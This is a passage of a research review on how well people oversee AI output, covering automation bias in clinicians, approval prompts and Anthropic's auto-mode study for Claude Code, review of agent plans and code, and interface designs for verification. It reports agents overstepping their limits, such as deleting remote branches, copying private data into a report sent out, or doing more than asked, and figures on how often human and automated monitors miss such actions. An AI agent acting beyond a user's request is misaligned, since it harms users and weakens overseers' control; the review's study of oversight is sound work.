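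The answers themselves seem to have misled people. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, participants who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deceptive models and 16% of the time on questions about which reply a user preferred. Picking at random from the three answers would have found it a third of the time. Participants could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so the wrong answers it preferred must have looked better to them too.

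An earlier study found no such loss. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people two possible answers to each of 122 questions on which the AI was not confident. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance, so the help did not clearly increase or reduce people's corrections of the AI's errors.

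### Doctors given faulty advice

Faulty advice also misleads doctors, who know their subject far better than most chatbot users do. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o's advice. One group got error-free advice, while the other got advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

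*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026), a paper on errors that doctors and AI models share, reports that physicians who received the faulty AI advice scored 14 to 18 percentage points lower than those who received correct advice. The correct advice probably raised the comparison group's scores, and the trial had no group without AI, so the gap does not show how much worse the faulty advice made physicians than they would have been alone.

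*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a study in which 223 health professionals took part in a simulated diagnostic task. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. According to the review, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often than specialists do.

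In an experiment with 27 radiologists, the very experienced ones were much better than the inexperienced ones at catching an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues asked the radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Their employer would therefore have seen little difference between the two groups until the AI made a mistake.

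A later trial found a way to reduce the damage from bad AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained serious errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not see this information (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

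The result is encouraging, but the other models helped detect the errors, so it doesn't show that doctors can find them unaided. The errors were also far more common than a hospital would accept. If the prevalence effect applies here, doctors would catch a smaller share of errors from a tool that makes one mistake in a hundred cases.

### When people and AI make the same mistakes

A second reader can correct only the mistakes they would not make themselves. Suppose an AI misdiagnoses 10 of 100 patients, and a doctor working alone would also misdiagnose 10. The doctor's value as a check depends on whether both misdiagnose the same patients.

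| | Errors independent | Errors mostly coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the AI misdiagnoses | 10 | 10 |
| Of these, patients the doctor would also misdiagnose | 1 | 8 |
| AI errors the doctor could correct | 9 | 2 |

In the second case, even a doctor who examined every patient afresh and never deferred to the AI would catch only 20% of its errors. New evidence could raise that limit, for example if the AI's mistaken diagnosis prompted a test the doctor would not otherwise have ordered.

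Amoei and colleagues give an example between these extremes. In 1,000 hypothetical cases, the doctor is wrong in 95, the model is wrong in 75, and both are wrong in 15. The doctor could therefore correct at most 60 of the model's 75 errors, or 80%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about seven cases, and the doctor could correct up to about 90% of the model's errors.

People and AI are likely to make some of the same errors because some cases are hard for both. Amoei and colleagues note that breast lesions that are difficult for radiologists to diagnose are also difficult for AI. They compare this with a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance.

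People still complement an AI better than another AI does. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, where 0 means no association and 1 means identical errors. Zöller and colleagues, cited by Amoei and colleagues, likewise found that doctors differed more from models than models did from each other on 2,133 written medical cases. Choosing correctly between Sonnet and the unaided participants on every question would have given 78.0% accuracy in Shi and colleagues' study, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The researchers tried many ways to automate this choice, most based on confidence, but on average these did no better than always using the more accurate source.

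The overlap can also grow once people and models see each other's answers. With the model's help, Shi and colleagues' participants were right less often in the cases it got wrong. A model can also copy a doctor's errors. Amoei and colleagues cite a later analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which a model that answered after the doctor repeated all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When the model answered first, its list included them all in 3%. Amoei and colleagues therefore want doctors to record their own judgment before they see the model's, a form of cognitive forcing.

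Amoei and colleagues also want hospitals to measure how often doctors and a tool make the same errors on the hospital's own cases before adopting it. They know of no hospital that has published such a comparison. As an example, they suggest that a hospital reject a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance, and treat the test as inconclusive if the margin of error spans that limit. This test would need a great many cases. With the error rates in their example, a doctor and a model whose errors were independent would pass in 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

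### Where people do catch errors

People do not always defer to AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether statements were truthful or deceptive with advice from a model that was about 90% accurate. They were right only 76% of the time, so they must have rejected at least 15% of the model's correct judgments, and more if they also caught some of its errors. People can overrule an AI often without catching its errors, and these participants had little evidence to judge by, since humans are poor at detecting lies.

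People do much better when the fault is visible in the material they are judging. Shi and colleagues' participants recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for AI agents when they worked alone, 81.2% with one kind of AI help and 84.9% with the other. People can spot a dangerous step by reading the plan, without having to find a source or know an obscure fact. The colour change that marked wrong routes in the maze experiments probably worked for the same reason.

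In Skitka's flight simulator, students with an automated aid missed events even though the gauges were always on the screen. Unlike Shi and colleagues' participants, who only had to judge a plan, these students also had a joystick task that needed constant attention, and the aid appeared to be monitoring the gauges for them. Students without an aid had the same joystick task but caught 97% of the same events, because nothing else was monitoring the gauges. People can notice rare problems while they are busy, but they do so much less reliably once a machine seems to have taken over the task.

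Knowledge and motivation also help. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, presumably because they could judge the mammogram themselves. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who were accountable for their accuracy followed fewer wrong instructions. Payment had a similar effect in the film experiments, but even a motivated person who has never seen the film can do little except decline to answer or look for the answer elsewhere.

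When nothing visible points to a fault, programmers can look for evidence by running the code on inputs chosen to expose one. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) compares blatant and silent defects in code from an AI agent. A blatant defect makes the ready-made tests fail, and participants could not start the next task until those tests passed. Code with a silent defect passes all of these tests, so participants could find the defect only by reading the code closely or trying their own inputs, which the software allowed.

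People can miss silent defects even when they have the means to find them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They missed silent defects while feeling confident, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would distinguish faulty code from correct code. For example, if a function is supposed to remove duplicate customers from a list, testing it on a list without duplicates will produce the right result even if the function does nothing.

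## Whether users can supervise AI agents by approving their actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until someone acts on it, so the user has time to check it, but an agent may already have deleted a file or emailed a customer by the time the user reviews its work. Many agents therefore show the user an approval prompt, a request to allow the next action before it runs.

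Most actions by AI agents are harmless or easy to undo. When Anthropic had Claude classify about a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But users can't always tell in advance which actions those will be, and a coding agent may ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. Reviewing 200 requests at 30 seconds each would take an hour and 40 minutes.

### What a user needs to know

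Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works directly on the user's files. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in manual mode it asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user can allow the action, refuse it, or in some cases tell Claude Code not to ask again.

Approval prompts often contain too little information for a good decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, gives the example of a command to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but will do whatever the code in that file specifies. In 31 of the reports, the user had approved an uninformative prompt.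 In 80, the agent had run without asking, in some cases because the user wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

Even a user who understands the command has to decide whether it matches what they asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a software project). The agent tried to delete branches from the remote server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. To decide whether to approve the deletion, the user would have to notice where the branches were, remember their own wording and know whether anyone could restore them.

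Sometimes an action is a problem only because of what the agent did several steps earlier. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a report, then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the prompt shows that the report contains data the user wanted to keep private.

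Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
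| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference between the last two could be chance, but people clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. The extra information also doubled the time per decision and made the work feel more demanding. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. These volunteers had no other work to do, and on average half the requests they saw were unsafe, so a programmer in the middle of a project would probably do worse.

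### The Claude Code study

Anthropic published the largest study of approval prompts in August 2026, when it announced that it would stop using them by default. Users approved 97% of prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thinks many users approve reflexively, a habit known as approval fatigue.

A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point used that setting or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against taking such choices as a sign of growing trust, since fatigue or pressure to deliver may lead people to approve repeatedly.

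Anthropic's earlier usage data suggest a more favourable explanation for some users. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have been watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong, which takes less effort than approving every step.

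Auto mode, which replaces the prompts, uses a second AI model to review actions before they run. It blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or outside what the user asked for. Claude then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

To compare this check with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect.

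The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the automated check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so readers can work out the full comparison.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

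Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the two tended to miss the same ones.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the pattern described in the previous section, that people notice less when problems are rare. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Unless the command appeared at a random point, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

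Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used a model to judge how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

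This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Auto mode's advantage would disappear if they had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, because serious harm would then have been found in about 0.06% of all manual sessions and 0.07% of all auto mode sessions.

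### How far to trust the result

Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product that lets Claude work longer without interruption. It designed the tests, and its own safety systems selected the flagged sessions. That is a reason to want an independent replication, though the experiment's basic finding comes from a simple count of who approved what.

A more serious limitation is that the testers worked in a test environment, where a destructive command could not delete anything they cared about. The economic models described earlier imply that a tester who wanted to finish the session had little reason to read each prompt. Real stakes would probably help, but perhaps not enough. In the maze experiments, a bonus 50 times larger cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by a factor of about 2.5. If real stakes had the same effect here, the testers would have caught about 28% of the dangerous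 commands, still far below 89%.

The 97% approval rate is much weaker evidence of carelessness than the experiment is, because it shows very little about whether users refuse the right commands. If one prompt in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts, more than real users do. A user who approved every dangerous command but refused 3% of the safe ones, perhaps because they wanted something done differently, would also have an approval rate of about 97%.

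The automated check also needs to be tested for wrong blocks, because a check that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 dangerous commands. In March, Anthropic reported that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. This low rate makes it unlikely that the check did well in the experiment merely by blocking many commands. A wrong block usually does little harm, since Claude can try another approach.

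From 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Its documentation now lists auto mode as the default for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, with the warning that the mode "does not guarantee safety".

### Reviewing a plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests to approve individual actions. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and users see it before any work has begun, when it is easy to change direction. They also have only one plan to review, so they can spend several minutes reading it.

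The two figures measure different things, however. Users reject a plan in Claude Code by choosing "No, keep planning" and saying what they want changed. Many of these rejections are probably ordinary requests for revision, such as using a different software library. The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but researchers would have to insert errors into plans to find out how many users catch.

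People may also accept an agent's preferences without noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, which the researchers had picked at random. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Following the agent was not a mistake, since both options were defensible, but analysts this easy to steer may also approve a plan that contains a poor choice if the agent argues well for it.

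Approving a plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow it either. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. They put most of their effort into planning with the agent and reviewing its finished work, and rarely watched it in between. Several treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. One said, "I just look at the plan", and did not care what happened between the plan and the result. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required.

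Checking an agent's work at a few points during a task can catch mistakes earlier. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, a ten-step task has only a 35% chance of being entirely right, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places checkpoints where they should save the most time. They tested it with 48 people supervising simulated agents. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checkpoints, compared with 265 when people checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred having checkpoints.

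Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early but slightly increased it when the mistake came late. Six of each person's seven tasks contained a mistake, so the time saved would be smaller with a more reliable agent. In an earlier study, participants told Zhou and colleagues that checking every step would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and one said they would rather do the task themselves.

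### Reviewing finished work

Many programmers let the agent finish and then check the result. *Looks Fine to Me* studies this kind of review step by step. Its 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. One task in each round had a silent defect, meaning one that the ready-made tests did not detect. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The table shows how many of the 71 usable tasks with silent defects reached each step.

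| Step | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Repaired it | 9 | 17 |

In each round, participants also repaired one defect without a targeted test, bringing the totals repaired to 10 and 18. They left the other 43 of the 71 defects in place. In six of these cases, they relied on the required tests alone. In 23, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there, and in another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed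 to repair it.

In most failures, therefore, people had decided to check but had not worked out what to check for. In one task, the agent's code was meant to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance would not be zero.

In the second round, people were no more likely to make an extra check, but their checks were more successful. They recognised the defect in 19 of the 20 cases where they had produced evidence of it, compared with 11 of 15 in the first round. The overall repair rate rose from 28% to 51%. Participants may have improved because seeing their earlier results taught them what a hidden defect looks like, or because they had more practice. Everyone received the results, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

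Participants usually did not realize they had failed. In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful cases, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, but skill in the programming language did. Beginners repaired 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

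A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after one in which the tests had failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of this drop is very uncertain.

Participants repaired 39% of the silent defects overall, while Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of commands. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but finished work gives a reviewer more evidence, because they can run it, try unusual inputs and compare it with the original request. Participants who repaired a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, and nobody could spend that long on each of a hundred approval prompts.

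Reviewing an agent's work after it is finished is too late to prevent an action that cannot be undone. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of the code, but a user who finds a mistake in an email the agent has already sent cannot take it back.

### When human approval is still worth having

Approval prompts are most worth keeping for the few actions that could do serious and lasting damage. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that an organisation and its customers depend on. In March it wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on such systems.

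Its own figures support this caution. In the March tests, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Users can better judge whether they agreed to an action, since they know what they meant.

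Even an unreliable human check can be worthwhile if a mistake would be serious enough. Suppose that reading an approval prompt takes 30 seconds and that the user stops 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did. If a mistake would take ten minutes to fix, the check saves time only if more than 37% of the actions the user reviews are dangerous. If it would take 100 hours, the check saves time if more than about one in 1,600 is dangerous.

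If an automated check has already blocked most of the dangerous actions, the user's approval adds less. A user who caught dangerous actions at the testers' rate would stop only six more of every 1,053, and even with 100 hours at stake, checking would be worth the user's time only if about 1.5% of the actions were dangerous to begin with. If the user read carefully and stopped half of the dangerous actions that the automated check let through, checking would be worth the time even if only about 0.15% were dangerous to begin with.

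Asking for approval less often should reduce fatigue, but the experiment suggests it won't be enough. Even early in a session, before fatigue could build up, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. A prompt reserved for serious actions would also have to show what the action will change and whether anyone can reverse it, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends. Zhou and colleagues suggest making checkpoints mandatory for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

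Some professionals already divide their work this way. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies that use auto mode. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, turns it off when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health set it not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. These examples show that the arrangement is workable, but Anthropic chose the customers for an article promoting the product, so they don't show how common it is.

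Almost all of this evidence comes from programmers, who can read commands and often have backups. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps, but the safety figures it published covered only Claude Code. Approval prompts may be easier to understand when people ask an agent to deal with a landlord or cancel a subscription, because the prompts are about a message or a payment instead of code. But these people are less likely than programmers to be able to undo the action.

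## Whether interface design can make checking worthwhile

Approving an AI agent's action takes one click, while finding out whether the action is safe can take several minutes. An interface can narrow this gap by making the check quicker or acceptance slower. Many researchers who study how people use computers would start by making the check quicker. They think most users who skip checks do so because checking takes too long, not because they are lazy or badly informed, and would check if it took a few seconds. On this view, companies should build outputs that users can verify much faster than they could redo the work.

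This view already has some support. In the maze experiments, people accepted far fewer wrong answers to hard mazes when they could follow the AI's route with their eyes. In Lijo's model, fewer mistakes get through when checking is quicker, but not always when the AI is more accurate. A better interface also reaches every user at once, including people at home, who get no training from an employer and can't be sanctioned by a court.

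### Explanations that let users verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Fok and Weld think a faithful account of the AI's reasoning, which many researchers had wanted explanations to give, matters much less for a single decision, because it may leave the user no better able to tell whether the conclusion is true.

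They compare two explanations that both consist of highlighted text. In the first, an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that says so. The reader can confirm the answer in seconds. In the second, an AI says that a film review is positive and highlights a phrase praising the special effects. The phrase did influence the AI, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The reader has to read the whole review to discover this, and by then has done the task without the AI.

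What an explanation can prove also depends on the question. A valid route through a maze proves that the exit can be reached. If the route goes through a wall, another route may still exist. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest routes to all three. Someone who asks an assistant for the cheapest flight has the same problem, since a link to one flight doesn't rule out a cheaper one.

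When users can verify answers, even a poor AI is useful. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*, and a user who rejects a wrong answer then solves the task alone with probability *h*. Together they are right with probability

a + (1 − a) × h

In Fok and Weld's example, the AI labels 10% of images correctly and the person 80%. Together they reach 82%, because the person accepts the AI's label only when it is right.

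A similar calculation shows how quick a check must be for the AI to be worth using. If a check takes *v* minutes and the whole task takes *D* minutes by hand, then checking the AI's answer and redoing the failures takes v + (1 − a) × D on average. This is quicker than working by hand if v is less than a × D. With an AI that is right 90% of the time and a 20-minute task, a check of under 18 minutes saves time. But the user can also accept the answer unread, which takes no time. Whether the user will bother to check therefore depends on the checking threshold, which usually requires a much quicker check.

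Fok and Weld tested their argument against 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification, and only three showed such a gain. In those three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but five successes are few, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Their argument also implies that design can do little for decisions where no explanation can verify the AI's answer, such as a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

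### Bringing the evidence to the claim

To check an ordinary citation, a reader has to open the page, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. Designers can remove most of the first two steps. The interface in *Attribution Gradients* (2025) lets readers split a complicated sentence into separate claims, see excerpts that support or contradict each one, and jump to the excerpt's place in the source. The contradicting excerpts matter because supporting ones alone can mislead. Some products already show evidence inside the chat window. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives Consensus and Google Gemini's "Double-check response" feature as examples.

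Other designs save reading in the same way. If software marks every difference between two versions of a contract, the user can skip the unchanged pages. A set of tests also reduces how much code the user has to read, but only for the behavior the tests cover.

*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) surveyed 203 peer reviewers. Of these, 47% said that verifying citations in the text took substantial mental effort, and about 14% wanted help such as a pop-up card or sidebar showing the cited source.

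He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, compared four ways of showing sources. The 372 participants used an AI research assistant to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the United States should provide universal health care. One group saw source details in a card when they hovered over a citation. Another saw the details in a sidebar, level with the sentence that cited the source. A third group saw a list of sources at the end of the answer, and the fourth had to open the list to see it.

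Hover cards let people look at a source without losing their place. When answers contained many citations, the sidebar worked best, and its users scored higher than the others on critical thinking, which software graded, and on combining evidence. Everyone had to cite at least four sources and watch a video on how to inspect them. The experiment therefore shows which layout suits people who are already working with sources, but not whether a layout leads people to open sources unprompted or to reject more false claims.

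Dividing an answer into steps can help people reject false claims, but it can also make them rely too little on good advice. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people checked claims that combined several facts, such as that a trade treaty extended the multilateral trading system to services and that every member of the World Trade Organization had joined it. Some participants checked each fact separately, with the documents the AI had used. They resisted misleading advice better than people who judged the whole claim at once, but they sometimes relied too little on good advice and were no more accurate overall. Results got worse when people were also asked to consider how useful each document was, probably because the extra step was too demanding.

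Even a perfect display of evidence can't show users what the evidence leaves out. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for food scientists that shows the evidence before the AI's answer, so that the answer doesn't influence how they read the evidence. Six people with experience in food science used it to trace errors back to the retrieved facts, and some noticed gaps because they knew the field. None of them could detect a fact that was missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge. For a layperson asking about a medicine, the missing fact could be an important drug interaction.

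### Marking the uncertain parts

An interface can mark the parts of an answer that are most likely to be wrong, instead of showing evidence for everything, so that the user knows what to check. This worked well in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an experiment on choosing a product with AI search. When colour showed that the AI had low confidence in a measurement, people were more likely to ask a follow-up question about it, and their accuracy more than doubled. They rated the experience slightly lower, at 3.7 or 3.9 out of 5 compared with 4.2 without colours, though the difference could be chance.

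A later experiment with harder questions found no such benefit. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people without medical jobs to judge an AI's answers to eight medical questions, half of which it had got wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty information, while others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading behind individual words.

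| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

The differences in accuracy, and most of the other differences, could be due to chance. A clear exception was that shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often overall, accepting more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones. None of the displays clearly changed how long people took.

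The failure was most likely due to the marks. The word shading was based on the probability the model gave each word. A model may give a correct word a low probability because several synonyms would have fitted, and it may give a wrong dose a high one. The other scores were the model's own ratings of its confidence, which are often too high. In the shopping experiment, by contrast, the colour marked one doubtful measurement that the user could settle by asking again.

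Marks are more useful if users can see for themselves what is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, and suggests that software could detect and highlight such contradictions. Users can confirm a contradiction by reading two sentences, but they have to take red shading behind a word on trust.

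### Making people think before they accept

Other designs leave checking as it is and make accepting an output harder. Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes users think before they can accept an output. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgments. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people form a general impression of an AI's competence and then stop reading its explanations.

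The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or choose an ingredient before seeing it. The three designs had similar effects, so the table combines their results.

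| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing cut overreliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected. People with no AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong, so forcing undid only part of the damage. It also made no difference to accuracy across all meals, because a small loss on the meals the AI got right nearly cancelled the large gain on the quarter it got wrong. The averages imply that people chose the right ingredient on about 67% of the meals the AI got right with forcing, and 72% without it.

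People found the forcing designs more complex, and participants who most liked and trusted the system tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. In the full task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, the designs clearly helped only people who enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

Later research has produced mixed results. A review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), lists cognitive forcing as having a positive influence and displays of the AI's uncertainty as having no effect. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in that study, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing may have made automation bias worse.

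Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on the plans that AI systems now show before they start work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

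People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, clearly fewer than those who answered the what-if questions but not clearly fewer than the control group. The groups didn't clearly differ in how often they rejected sound plans or in mental workload. Participants found the combination of both kinds of question more helpful than the assumptions questions alone, although it worked no better.

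Ghosh and colleagues recommend the questions about assumptions, but their data give little reason to prefer them to no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower with these questions than in the control group, which contradicts the simple averages. The researchers assigned people to the groups in rotation, but 60 finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If impatient people gave up on the questions, those who remained would have been unusually careful.

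Forcing may work better if it appears only when needed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested measures that depended on how much the user trusted the AI at that moment, such as a ten-second wait before deciding that was imposed only when trust was high. Across two kinds of task, people made the most accurate decisions when the interface responded to both excessive and insufficient trust. Experimenters can ask participants about their trust after every answer, but a chatbot would have to infer it from behaviour.

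### When users reject right answers too

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared both kinds of measure in one experiment. The 400 participants answered difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in a jar. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a bonus for correct answers. Some of the advice carried a disclaimer, some had its uncertain words highlighted, and some gave guidance without stating the answer.

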